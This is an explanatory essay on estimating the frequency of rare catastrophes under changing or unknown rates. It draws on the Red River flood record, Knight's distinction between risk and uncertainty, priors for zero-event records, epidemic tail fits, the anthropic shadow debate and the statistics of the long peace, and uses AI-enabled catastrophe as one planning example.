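# Planning for rare risks when their frequency is changing or unknown

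## Two planning problems: a known frequency that changes, and an unknown one

Planning for rare risks means deciding how much protection to buy against events that seldom or never happen but would do great harm if they did. The standard method, which comes from flood control and insurance, is to count past events, work out how often they occur, multiply that frequency by the damage they do, and compare the result with the cost of protection. This requires enough past events to count and a future that resembles the period the count covers. Many serious risks fail one of these conditions, and some fail both.

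One example is a planner in Fargo, North Dakota, on the Red River. Fargo and Moorhead, Minnesota, across the river, are building a flood defence at a cost of roughly $3 billion, according to the Metro Flood Diversion Authority's *Frequently Asked Questions*. When the flow exceeds 21,000 cubic feet per second (cfs), roughly a once-in-20-years level, gates will hold the river back and send the excess around the towns, according to the Authority's *How the FM Area Diversion Comprehensive Project Will Work*. Crews finished digging the 30-mile channel for this water in October 2026, according to Selvig's *Crews complete excavation of 30-mile channel for Fargo-Moorhead flood diversion* (2026). Operation should begin in spring 2027, according to Prairie Public's *FM Area Diversion receives $10M from Minnesota Bonding Bill* (2026).

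To decide how big a flood to build for, the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers, in *Appendix A-1c Hydrology* (2011), used the river's highest flow in each year from 1902 to 2009. These peaks were small in the dry period up to 1941 and much larger in the wet period afterwards. The estimated flood with a 1% chance of occurring in any year is 9,500 cfs based on the dry years alone, 34,700 cfs based on the wet years alone, and 33,000 cfs based on the full record plus two older floods. The Corps interpreted the increase as part of a cycle rather than an upward trend, because the two older floods, in 1882 and 1897, were large and came before the dry period, and because tree rings record even larger floods in earlier centuries. It had no way to tell when the wet period would end.

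A government planner might have to decide how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe that someone causes with the help of AI, such as the release of an engineered disease. No such catastrophe has happened, so she has no yearly figures to work from. She cannot say whether the chance per year is one in a hundred or one in a hundred thousand, or how fast it is changing as AI systems improve. She still has to set a budget, even if she sets it at zero.

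### The basic quantities

The United Nations disaster-reduction office (UNDRR), in its *Definition*, defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may kill or injure people, damage property, or disrupt a society or its environment. UNDRR excludes armed conflict, so a planner who wants to compare floods with wars needs a broader definition. A hazard alone is not a risk, since a flood in an empty valley harms nobody. PreventionWeb's *Understanding disaster risk* defines disaster risk as the likelihood of loss in a given period, which depends on who and what is exposed to the hazard.

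The rate of an event is the expected number of occurrences per unit of time or exposure, such as per year or per million flights. If events arrive independently at a rate of λ per year, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − e^(−λ). This chance is 86% when λ is 2 and 0.995% when λ is 0.01, so for rare events the yearly rate and the yearly probability are nearly equal.

A base rate is the frequency a planner estimates from past cases of the same kind, before considering the details of the present one. Those past cases are the reference class, and the choice of class can matter more than any later calculation. For example, the Red River's 2009 peak of 29,449 cfs is about a 50-year flood if the reference class is the years since 1942, but more than twice the size of a 500-year flood if it is the years up to 1941.

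Those phrases refer to the return period, the average waiting time until an event of at least a given size. A 100-year flood has a 1% chance of happening each year, and the U.S. Geological Survey's guide *100 year flood* points out that two can come in successive years. Over a 30-year mortgage, a house that only a 100-year flood can reach has a 26% chance of flooding at least once (1 − 0.99^30), and over a century the chance is 63%.

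All of this assumes a stationary process, one whose probabilities do not change over time. A nonstationary process may change gradually (a trend) or abruptly (a change point). *Nonstationary Flood Frequency Analysis Using Regression in the North-Central United States* (2025), another Geological Survey study, found a statistically significant trend or change point at 153 long-running river gauges in nine north-central states. It also found little consensus on how, or whether, to adjust flood estimates for such changes. Some hydrologists have declared stationarity dead because of climate change, but *Comment on the Announced Death of Stationarity* replied that this was premature.

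Expected loss is probability times harm. If a 100-year flood would do $10 billion of damage to an unprotected town, the expected loss from a flood of that size is 1% of $10 billion, or $100 million a year. (A full calculation adds up the products for floods of every size.) Suppose the AI planner puts the harm from her catastrophe at $10 trillion. The expected loss is $100 billion a year if the annual probability is one in a hundred, and $100 million a year if it is one in a hundred thousand. The formula applies to both planners, but the AI planner's range is so wide that it could justify almost any budget.

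### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The usual names for the two planners' situations, "risk" and "uncertainty", come from the economist Frank Knight. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), he used "risk" for cases where people know how outcomes are distributed over a group of similar instances, either by calculation or from statistics. He used "uncertainty" for cases where they do not know this, generally because the situation is too nearly unique to be grouped with others. A fair die is the clearest example of risk. Fire insurance is a less exact one, because no two buildings are quite alike and the insurer has to count fires instead of calculating. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory faces uncertainty. He has an opinion about how the expansion will turn out, and perhaps a second opinion about how far to trust the first, but he has no statistics on sufficiently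 similar factories.

Knight's distinction is easy to confuse with the one between chance variation and lack of knowledge, which he illustrated with an urn holding three red balls for every black one. A man who knows this proportion gives red a 75% chance, but he still can't tell which ball will come next, because the draw is a matter of chance. A man who knows only that the urn holds both colours has to bet as if the odds were even. He faces chance too, but he also lacks knowledge that he could get by counting the balls.

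The difference hardly matters for a single bet. Knight observed that when only one instance is at issue, people act on an estimate just as they would on a measured probability. The difference matters a great deal once evidence starts to arrive. Suppose one planner knows that a disaster has a 1% chance each year, and another thinks the yearly chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%. Both give 1% for next year, but only the second can improve that estimate by keeping watch. If the disaster happens that year, the first planner stays at 1%, while the second should move to about 1.8%. After a hundred quiet years instead, the second should be down to about 0.35%.

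Things get worse when people cannot even agree on what to be unsure about. Marchau, Walker and colleagues (2019), in *Decision Making Under Deep Uncertainty*, a handbook of planning methods, apply the term "deep uncertainty" where experts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the outside conditions, the way the system works, or which outcomes matter and how much. Disagreement over values counts here, which it did not for Knight. The book grades uncertainty in four levels between complete certainty and total ignorance:

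| Level | What the planner can say about the future | Usual treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | It will be much like the past, as with mail delivery | Change the inputs a little and see whether the answer moves |
| 2 | A model or a few futures, with probabilities, as in choosing a supermarket queue | Compare expected outcomes |
| 3 | A short list of plausible futures, without probabilities | Find a plan that does acceptably in most of them, like keeping an umbrella in the car |
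| 4a | Many plausible futures, within some bounds | Explore a great many of them, act, monitor and adapt |
| 4b | Only that nobody knows | Stay ready to adapt to surprises |

Deep uncertainty is level 4. The Channel Tunnel between England and France is an example of planners treating deep uncertainty as shallow. Most forecasts of its traffic left out competition from low-cost airlines and the price cuts that ferry companies would make in response. Twenty years after the tunnel opened in 1994, passenger numbers still had not reached the predicted level.

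Fargo is at level 2, though less firmly than its century of data suggests. To combine its dry and wet estimates, the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers needed a probability that the river would still be in its wet state in a given future year. It chose 100% for the start of the project and 65% for year 50, which is roughly the share of wet years in the record. For year 25 it chose 80% as a reasonable value in between. The 80% is an estimate in Knight's sense, used in an otherwise statistical calculation. The AI planner is at level 4 for most purposes. She may be able to leave that level for narrower questions, such as how often a particular safeguard fails under test.

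Anyone who must bet can be pushed into giving odds, and the AI planner's budget will imply some probability whether or not she writes it down. One could therefore object that deep uncertainty is only a reluctance to name a number. This seems partly right, but odds that one person gives under pressure may not persuade the finance ministry, and they may shift a hundredfold when she changes one assumption. These are practical reasons to treat such odds differently from Fargo's, even for someone who thinks every belief is a probability.

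### Four cases, and the ground between them

Two questions separate the main kinds of problem: does the planner know the rate, and does she know its trend?

| | Trend known | Trend unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Rate known | Insured floods | Interstate war |
| Rate unknown | A new technology whose use is growing | An unprecedented catastrophe |

Flood insurance is an example of the easier problem, in which the frequency is known but can change. USGS's *100-Year flood* (2010) recounts that in the 1960s the US government based its National Flood Insurance Program on the 1% flood, which has a 1% chance of happening in any year, because that level seemed a fair balance between protecting the public and overregulating it. When a new dam or suburb changes how water reaches a river, hydrologists can see the cause and re-estimate the frequency. Insurers also benefit from grouping many cases together,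 which Knight called consolidation. If 10,000 houses each have a 1% chance of flooding in a year and flood independently, an insurer can expect about 100 claims a year, and between 80 and 120 in most years. Houses on the same river don't flood independently, so the insurer has to spread its policies over many rivers.

Historians have enough cases of interstate war to work out an average rate, but researchers dispute whether that rate has fallen. A planner therefore may not know whether to use the long-run rate or a lower, more recent one.

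A new technology can present the opposite problem, in which the planner knows how fast the expected number of accidents is growing but not how large it is. Suppose that a new type of battery has never caused a fatal fire, and that the number in use doubles every year. Nobody knows the rate of fatal fires per battery, but if it stays constant, the expected number of fatal fires per year also doubles annually, and after five years it is 32 times what it was.

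A planner facing an unprecedented catastrophe knows neither. The AI planner has this problem. Forecasters give probabilities for an AI catastrophe, but their estimates differ widely, and the capabilities that drive the hazard are changing.

Real cases fall between these extremes, which Knight considered ideals. He thought that no group of instances is perfectly uniform and that hardly any judgment lacks all basis for comparison. Fargo resembles an insured flood in some ways, but uncertainty about whether the wet years are half of a cycle or the start of something new makes it more like war. The flood rate is also uncertain, because a 108-year record contains, on average, only about one 100-year flood. The Corps therefore had to extend a curve fitted mostly to smaller floods. The AI planner has some evidence to draw on from near misses, laboratory tests and accidents with other technologies.

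### Questions for sorting a problem

Since most problems are mixtures, it helps to ask about the parts separately. Five questions do most of the sorting.

1. How many events are on record? USGS asks for at least ten years of data before anyone calculates a flood's return period, and prefers thirty. With a long record the planner can estimate the rate directly and go on to test it for a trend. With a handful of events, or none, her first task is to find out what so short a record can rule out.

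2. Is the cause understood? When it is, she can build an estimate from the steps that would have to occur, even if the whole sequence never has. When it is not, she will have to lean more on the judgment of forecasters. A long record does not settle this question. The Corps had a century of flows and no hydrological explanation for the split in 1941, so it looked for statistical evidence instead.

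3. Is it still the same cause? If so, old counts carry over to the future. If the cause has changed, the task is to model the change and plan for where the rate is going. *Nonstationary Flood Frequency Analysis Using Regression in the North-Central United States* gives a sensible test: adjust the estimate when a known mechanism can reasonably explain the change and is likely to go on working for the life of the project.

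4. Do competent models agree? They need to agree only closely enough to support the same decision. The Corps put Fargo's 1% flood at 34,700 cfs if the wet state continues, 33,000 on the full record, and 31,304 with the weights for year 50. These differ by about a tenth, so the planner can size the defence without settling the argument about cycles. The project's engineers did use a 100-year flow of 33,000 cfs under a 2017 task force, according to Houston Moore (2024). Where models agree this well, expected loss is a good guide. Where they differ a thousandfold, as they might for the AI planner, she needs a decision rule that does not depend on agreed probabilities.

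5. Can the decision be reversed? A monitoring programme can start small and grow or close next year, so the work goes into deciding in advance what evidence would change it. A 30-mile channel is hard to undo, and so is the public release of an AI model that others can copy. For decisions like these the planner should do more of the analysis before acting, and should look for a first step that leaves the later ones open.

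## Estimating a frequency from few or no occurrences

A record with no events can still rule out some rates. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so a planner who worries about nuclear war has roughly 80 years of data and no events. If the rate had been 0.2 a year, the chance of going 80 years without one would have been about one in nine million, so she can rule that rate out. The record is much less useful for telling low rates apart, because 80 years without a nuclear war would be 92% likely at a rate of 0.001 a year and 99% likely at 0.0001.

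### A clean record and a prior

These figures come from the Poisson model, which assumes that events arrive independently and at a constant rate λ. The chance of exactly k events in T years is (λT)^k × e^(−λT) / k!, which for k = 0 is e^(−λT). To find the highest rate reasonably compatible with her record, the planner sets e^(−80λ) equal to 5% and gets 3.7% a year. Since −ln(0.05) is about 3, she could have divided 3 by 80. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. After T years without an event, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/T.

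If the true rate were 3.7% or more, a record this clean would occur at most one time in twenty. So 3.7% is a sensible upper bound, but it is a poor figure for a budget, which needs an expected loss. To calculate that, the planner must average over all the rates that might be true, which requires a prior, her probability distribution over λ before seeing the data.

The convenient prior for the rate λ is a gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−bλ) and whose mean is a/b. A record of k events in T years has a likelihood proportional to λ^k × e^(−λT). Multiplying the prior by this likelihood gives another gamma distribution, with a + k in place of a and b + T in place of b, so the prior works like an earlier record of a events in b years. The new mean rate is (a + k)/(b + T), and the chance of no event in the next t years is ((b + T)/(b + T + t))^(a + k).

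| Prior | a | b | Mean yearly rate after 80 quiet years | Chance of an event in the next 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jeffreys | 0.5 | 0 | 0.6% | 11% |
| Uniform | 1 | 0 | 1.25% | 20% |
| Informed: like one event in 1,000 years | 1 | 1,000 | 0.09% | 1.8% |

Statisticians use the first two priors when they want to assume little. The uniform prior treats all rates as equally likely. The statistician Harold Jeffreys designed his so that the answer stays the same whether one describes the hazard by its rate or by its average waiting time. The uniform prior gives twice the rate that the Jeffreys prior does. The third prior suits a planner who has reason to expect about one event in a thousand years. Eighty years without an event lower the estimate only from 0.1% to 0.09% a year.

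The choice of prior matters less as events accumulate. With one event in 80 years, the Jeffreys and uniform priors give 1.9% and 2.5%. With ten events they give 13.1% and 13.8%, a difference too small for the planner to worry about.

When the record contains only zeros, outside information is more useful than a clever choice of prior. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, recall that President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the 1962 missile crisis at between one in three and even. If he was right, that year alone carried as much risk as 80 years at a steady 0.5% to 0.9% a year. This range happens to be close to the Jeffreys figure, but Kennedy's estimate wasn't based on statistics either.

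### Laplace's rule of succession

An older method counts trials instead of time. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession puts the chance of success on the next trial at (S + 1)/(N + 2) after S successes in N trials. The rule follows from a uniform prior on the probability of success per trial and amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record. According to Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession*, Laplace applied it to 5,000 years of sunrises and got odds of about 1.8 million to one that the sun would rise the next day. If each year is a trial and a nuclear war counts as a success, 80 years without one gives a 1/82 chance, or 1.2%, of a nuclear war in the next year.

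The difficulty is deciding what counts as a trial. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) describes two seismologists whose region has gone ten years without an earthquake. One treats the decade as a single trial and finds a 2/3 chance that the next decade will be quiet too. The other treats it as ten yearly trials and gets 11/21, or 52%. Before seeing any data, the first had given a quiet decade a 1/2 chance, while the second, without meaning to, had given it only 1/11.

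Dividing the decade into ever shorter trials lowers the answer toward 1/2. More generally, in this limit the chance of no event in the next t years is (1 + t/T)^(−(S + 1)), where S is now the number of events in T years. Sevilla and Erdil recommend this time-invariant rule in place of Laplace's original. It is the gamma formula with the uniform prior on the rate, so it gives the nuclear planner the same 20% for the next 20 years.

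They add a correction for records that begin with an event. A list of pandemics that each killed more than 3% of humanity might have three entries, starting with the Antonine Plague in the second century. If the list starts there only because that was the first known case, that case was certain to be included and should not count. The exponent then drops from S + 1 to S, which lowers the estimated chance of another such pandemic in the next century from about 19% to about 15%. For the same reason, a planner whose record starts in 1945 leaves out that year's atomic bombings.

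The imaginary event can matter more when there are few real ones. In 2022 Sevilla and Erdil estimated the chance that Chile would have another earthquake of magnitude 8 or more before 2030. Using the last three such earthquakes, they got 62% from a prior with no imaginary event and 76% from Laplace's rule applied month by month. Using fourteen earthquakes, going back to 1906, they got 56% from the prior with no imaginary event and about 60% from Laplace's rule applied year by year.

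When something has never happened, the only event in the calculation is the imaginary one, which tends to make the estimate too high. Under the time-invariant rule, a reactor design that has run for one year without a meltdown has a 50% chance of one in the next year. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* traces the same fault in the original rule to the 50% chance it gives the event on the first trial. *Rethinking Laplace’s Rule of Succession* objects to the uniform prior, which treats a probability between 0 and 0.0001 as just as likely as one between 0.3456 and 0.3457. Many processes succeed only in rare edge cases, so the first range deserves more weight. Sevilla and Erdil accept that their rule does badly when the record is short and there is good reason to expect a long wait. Most new technologies fit this description, so for them the rule is better as a starting point than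 as an estimate.

### Choosing what to count, and per what

The planner has to choose k and T before using any of these formulas. For example, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues estimated an upper limit on the rate at which natural hazards would drive humanity extinct. *Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years, which makes a rate above one in 87,000 a year unlikely. For the whole genus *Homo*, the record is 2 million years long and the limit falls to one in 870,000 a year.

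Neither class is clearly right. The longer record is useful only if earlier humans faced roughly the same extinction rate as we do. It also obscures extinctions within the genus, which survived even though *Homo erectus* died out after more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* after about 700,000. A broader class usually provides more data, but its members resemble the case in question less closely. Forecasters disagree in the same way about which class AI belongs to.

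The unit of exposure can matter just as much. Suppose a delivery drone has made a million flights in five years without killing anyone, and its operator plans two million flights next year. Applied to years, the rule of three gives at most 3/5, or 0.6, fatal accidents a year. Applied to flights, it gives at most 3 per million flights, or 6 next year, which is ten times higher.

The right unit for counting trials is the one in which the rate stays roughly constant. If each flight carries its own small risk, that unit is the flight. But if every drone runs the same software, one fault could bring many of them down on the same day, so a million flights would amount to far fewer than a million independent trials. The number of software versions might be a better count, but then the operator has only a handful of trials and knows little about the next version. Anyone counting hours of use for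 a deployed AI system has the same problem.

### Extrapolating from smaller events

A planner with no catastrophes on record may have plenty of smaller events. If their sizes follow a regular pattern, she can fit a curve to them and extend it, as the Army Corps did for Fargo's floods. For sizes above some threshold μ, the standard curve is the generalized Pareto distribution. It puts the chance that an event above the threshold also exceeds size x at

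(1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

where σ sets the scale and ξ the shape of the tail. If ξ is negative, there is a largest possible event. If it is zero, the formula becomes an exponential and very large events are vanishingly rare. If it is positive, the tail approaches a power law, in which every tenfold increase in size divides the chance by the same factor. With a ξ of 1 or more, the average size is infinite.

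Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, fitted this curve to 395 epidemics that began between 1600 and 1945. They stopped there because vaccines and treatments changed how later epidemics ended. They measured size by intensity, which is deaths per year as a share of the world's population, and had death tolls and durations for 182 of the epidemics. The fit gave μ = 0.001 and σ = 0.0113 deaths per thousand people per year, and ξ = 1.40, with 38% of the epidemics above the threshold.

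The Spanish flu of 1918–1920 had an intensity of 5.7. Putting that into the formula and multiplying by 38% gives 0.35%, so about one epidemic in 285 should be at least as intense. A yearly figure also requires the number of epidemics per year, which varied ninefold over the record. Marani and colleagues therefore kept the size curve fixed and let the number of epidemics change from one 20-year window to the next.

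| Event | Intensity (deaths per 1,000 people per year) | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish flu, at the epidemic rate of its own time | 5.7 | 91 years |
| Spanish flu, at the rate of 2000–2019 | 5.7 | 400 years |
| Spanish flu, if new diseases emerge three times as often as now | 5.7 | 127 years |
| COVID-19 as recorded | 0.33 | 59 years |
| COVID-19 without interventions, assuming eight times the deaths | 2.63 | 209 years |

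The study became known for its estimate that a person has a 38% chance of living through a pandemic like COVID-19. This figure uses the last row and a lifetime of 100 years: 1 − (1 − 1/209)^100. For a pandemic of the intensity that the world actually recorded, the same sum gives 82%. (The journal published a correction to the study in March 2023, which anyone using the figures should consult.)

The 400-year estimate has a 95% interval of 332 to 489 years. Marani and colleagues got this interval by randomly changing each recorded intensity by up to 50% and refitting the curve 10,000 times. It therefore allows for errors in the historical records, but not for the possibility that the tail isn't a generalized Pareto. A rough calculation shows how much the estimate depends on the tail. It keeps the 59-year wait for COVID's recorded intensity and extends a pure power law from there to the Spanish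 flu, which was 17 times as intense. With the fitted exponent (1/ξ, about 0.71), the wait is about 450 years, near the published figure. With an exponent of 1 it is about 1,000 years, and with an exponent of 2 about 17,600.

In *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, Cirillo and Taleb (2020) studied the death tolls of 72 epidemics, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. They concluded that the tail is a power law so heavy that the average is infinite. Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, compared the same figures with a log-normal distribution, which also allows very large events but has a finite average. Corral's follow-up paper, *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* (2020), concluded that a power law may fit, but that distributions with less heavy tails could explain the data equally well. Only a few of the 72 epidemics are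 in the far tail, which makes it hard to tell these distributions apart.

The dispute matters most to a planner who wants to calculate expected loss by multiplying probability by harm. No epidemic can kill more people than there are, so the true average is finite, but under an exponent of 0.71 it depends heavily on the largest epidemic she considers. Each time she raises that limit tenfold, her expected loss roughly doubles. In an earlier conference abstract, Marani and colleagues extended their curve to a pandemic that kills most of humanity and got an average wait of less than 12,000 years. Such a pandemic would have to be nearly 90 times as intense as the Spanish flu, the most extreme in their record, so the estimate comes almost entirely from the formula.

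Tail extrapolation also requires that large events be bigger versions of small ones. This is plausible for rainfall but doubtful for an engineered disease, because natural outbreaks are a poor guide to what a designer would aim for.

### Survival as evidence

The ceilings on natural extinction come from the same calculation as the rule of three, but with cut-offs other than 5%. At a constant extinction rate μ, the chance of surviving 200,000 years is e^(−200,000μ). This is 10% when μ is one in 87,000 a year, and about one in a million when μ is one in 14,000. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider it nearly certain that the rate is below one in 14,000 and likely that it is below one in 87,000. This method is attractive because it covers unknown natural hazards as well as known ones, while a list of hazards might leave something out. Geologists' estimates can differ widely even for known hazards,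 and two studies put the average wait for an eruption of at least 1,000 cubic kilometres at 17,000 years and 1.1 million years.

The bound holds only for risks that have stayed constant or fallen. Nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI are too recent for humanity's 200,000 years of survival to be evidence about the risks they pose.

A more basic worry is that survival may not be evidence of low risk when only survivors can be observed. Someone who studies the diets of centenarians will find that none of them died young, whatever they ate, because he chose them for their age. If he had picked the same people in their twenties and they had all reached 100, he would have learned something about the diet. An engineer who estimates how often dams fail by inspecting only the dams still standing makes the same mistake, and humanity may make it too when it judges risks from its own past.

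*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that the historical record understates the frequency of catastrophes that could have killed everyone, because people can only observe a past that humanity survived. In the paper's simplest model, a catastrophe such as a supervolcanic eruption has probability P of happening in some past period, and humanity has probability Q of surviving it. The probability that people alive today find the catastrophe in their past is then PQ/(1 − P + PQ). With P = 0.5 and Q = 0.1 this is 1/11, so the true probability is 5.5 times the one suggested by the survivors' record. The ratio grows without limit as Q approaches zero. The paper concludes that history gives no reliable estimate for events that would certainly kill everyone. It advises correcting for the effect wherever the evidence comes from the Earth's record, as with craters and volcanic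 ash.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that this calculation leaves out the probability of surviving. Suppose that humanity has lived through eleven such periods with one eruption, that Q is still 0.1, and that P is either 1/2 or 1/11. Among worlds that survive all eleven periods, a record with exactly one eruption is 3.9 times as likely when P is 1/2, which is the shadow. But surviving all eleven periods is 281 times as likely when P is 1/11. Together, these favour 1/11 by 72 to 1. Ignoring survival and counting eruptions like heads in eleven coin tosses also gives 72 to 1. The evidence from survival therefore cancels the shadow, and the observed frequency is a fair guide.

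*Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post, uses Russian roulette to test a possible defence of the shadow, that survival should not count as evidence because nobody could have observed the alternative. One gun fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. A player picks one at random, pulls the trigger and lives. If his survival were not evidence about which gun he holds, he should be as willing to switch guns for a second round as to keep the one he has. But players who always switch have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of living through both rounds, while players who keep the same gun have about a 50% chance. According to the post, the shadow can still be defended by assuming a great many inhabited planets and treating oneself as a random draw from the observers who live at the same point in their planet's history. It is hard to see why a planner should choose that group over any other.

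The critics seem to have the stronger argument, though Thomas admits that one step in it, about how to reason before knowing who one is, will stay controversial. The dispute makes little practical difference to the extinction bound. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried several corrections for survivorship and found that the correction less than doubles the bound if the transition from early humans to scientific observers can happen by chance at any time. The correction is large only if that transition almost always takes close to 200,000 years, which they find implausible. Thomas argues that even the small correction is a mistake.

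### When the calculation itself may be wrong

Some estimates of a disaster's probability are so low that no record could confirm them. They come from arguments, which can be wrong. For example, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, in remarks at Oxford, mentioned probabilities below 10^(−40) for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider.

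Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, work out what follows. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the report's argument is sound. The argument is either sound or unsound, so the total probability is the sum of the two cases:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The report gives only P(X | A). Suppose that this is one in a billion, that the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The first term is then about 0.000000001 and the second is 0.000001. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and 99.9% of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Lowering the report's figure from one in a billion to one in a trillion would reduce the total by only about 0.1%.

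One in a thousand may be too low a guess for the chance that an argument is flawed. One study that Ord and colleagues cite estimated that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Another found errors in roughly 11% of a sample of statistical results in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, mostly from rounding and copying.

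An argument can also fail because its model or theory is inadequate, even if its arithmetic is correct. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years before anyone knew that radioactivity heats it. Ord and colleagues therefore split the chance that an argument is sound into the chances that its theory is adequate, that its model is adequate given the theory, and that its calculations are correct. A reviewer can then at least consider each one separately.

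Their main test case is the Large Hadron Collider, but they also examine an older collider at Brookhaven in New York. One safety analysis for Brookhaven used an argument with about 30 steps to put the chance of producing dangerous "strange matter" below two in a billion per year of operation. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of an error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of containing one, more than a million times the estimate. They also report that, after the collider had been running for five years, other researchers found the analysis was flawed because it ignored the anthropic shadow. If Thomas is right, the original analysis was sound on that point and the correction was mistaken. Since either the analysis or the correction was wrong, competent people published an error about whether a machine could destroy the Earth.

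Doubt about an estimate means the true probability could be lower or higher, but a probability of one in a billion can fall only slightly, while it can rise a great deal. Ord and colleagues also address the objection that their method would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. They argue that without any plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil is just as likely to end it, so the two risks cancel. They then apply the method to their own reasoning. If there is a 90% chance that this reasoning is wrong and the report's figure should stand, the estimate is still about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's.

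A second, independent argument for safety greatly reduces the error term. If each argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the error term in the example falls to one in a billion. But if the arguments share an assumption that has a one in 10,000 chance of being false, the error term is still one in ten million, and a third argument that rests on the same assumption will not lower it.

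The correction matters much less when the estimate is already high. Ord and colleagues point out that a small chance of error hardly changes an estimate of 10%. The probabilities of disaster that people propose for AI are far from tiny, as *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes, but the correction can still matter there because the chance that an argument about AI is wrong is surely higher than one in a thousand. If the planner thinks a 10% estimate has an even chance of resting on a bad argument, and would estimate 1% without that argument, she should use 5.5%.

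The remaining term, P(X | not A), is the chance of catastrophe if the argument fails, and Ord and colleagues consider it the hardest to estimate. The planner can reasonably use the probability she would have assigned without the argument, and a long record again helps her estimate it. If the one-in-a-billion report is about human extinction from a natural hazard, the survival record suggests a probability of at most about one in 87,000 a year, which brings the total to no more than about one in 80 million. For a new technology she has no such record, so her estimate depends almost entirely on her prior.

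## Finding out whether the frequency is changing

The formulas for short records all assume a constant rate. Checking that assumption takes many more events than estimating the rate does, which is a problem for a planner who has few events.

Suppose a river has flooded a town once every ten years on average, and the rate then doubles to once every five years. A planner wants to know how long she must keep records to detect the change. She accepts the conventional 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling, which statisticians call the power of the test. She uses a one-sided test because she is looking only for a rise.

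In 90 years she expects 9 floods at the old rate and 18 at the new one. By the Poisson formula, the old rate would produce 14 or more floods 7.4% of the time and 15 or more 4.1% of the time, so she has to set the alarm at 15. If the rate has doubled, she has a 79% chance of counting at least 15 floods, and one more year of records raises that to 80%, so she needs about 90 years of records.

Only the expected numbers of events matter here, so the time needed grows in proportion to the return period.

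| Event and change | Record needed | Events that raise the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 10 years, rises by half | about 300 years | 40 |
| Once in 10 years, doubles | about 90 years | 15 |
| Once in 100 years, doubles | about 900 years | 15 |
| Once in 100 years, rises tenfold | about 30 years | 2 |
| Once a month, doubles | about 9 months | 15 |

Doubling the rate of a once-a-decade flood adds nine floods over 90 years, and doubling the rate of a once-a-century flood adds nine over 900 years. A planner who insists on this standard of proof before she acts should therefore expect about nine extra disasters while she waits. Nobody could ever gather such proof for a catastrophe that nobody would survive.

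Ninety years is also enough only if she knows the old rate exactly. If she has to estimate it from earlier records, she needs nearly 200 years of data on each side of the change.

She can shorten the wait by counting something more common, such as high water that doesn't reach the town. The methods review *Nonstationary weather and water extremes* (Slater, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) notes that counts of events above a threshold generally reveal changes better than measures of size do, partly because they use more data. But she can learn about disasters from these counts only if minor and major events become more frequent together, and on one of the Texas rivers discussed below they did not.

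### The long peace

No war since 1945 has come near the 16.6 million battle deaths of the Second World War. Historians call this period the long peace, and researchers disagree about whether it reflects a lower rate of large wars or a run of luck.

In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, Clauset (2019) examined the 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 in the Correlates of War dataset, the usual source for this debate. He found that they fit a model Lewis Fry Richardson proposed in the mid-20th century, in which wars begin at a constant rate and their sizes follow a power law. A new war began every 1.91 years on average, and for gaps of at least a year the fitted rate is 0.428 a year. Above 7,061 battle deaths, the density of war sizes falls with an exponent of 1.53. This tail is very heavy: about 30% of the wars that reach a given death toll in this range would be expected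 to reach ten times that toll.

Clauset calls a war large if it caused at least 26,625 battle deaths, which puts it in the top quarter of the 95 wars he studied. Nineteen large wars began from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, but only five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. To see whether luck could explain the drop, he kept each war's starting year but gave it a size drawn at random from the 95, and repeated this many times. About 62% of the simulated histories contained a stretch of 64 years or more with five or fewer large wars.

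At the average rate for the whole record, 24 large wars in 181 years, a 64-year period chosen in advance has only a 15% chance of being so peaceful. The 62% is higher because it is the chance of such a period occurring anywhere in the 181 years, which is the fair comparison for people who noticed the peace first and then asked whether it was unusual. Someone who had predicted in 1940 that large wars would become rarer could reasonably use the 15%, though even that would not be statistically significant at the 5% level.

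Clauset also simulated future wars and found that the postwar pattern would have to last about another 100 years before it stood out from a constant process at the usual 5% level. Even with no large wars after 2003, the wait would be only a few decades shorter. He acknowledges that 95 wars with such a heavy tail give any test little power. His result therefore rules out a dramatic change in the rate of large wars, but not a moderate one.

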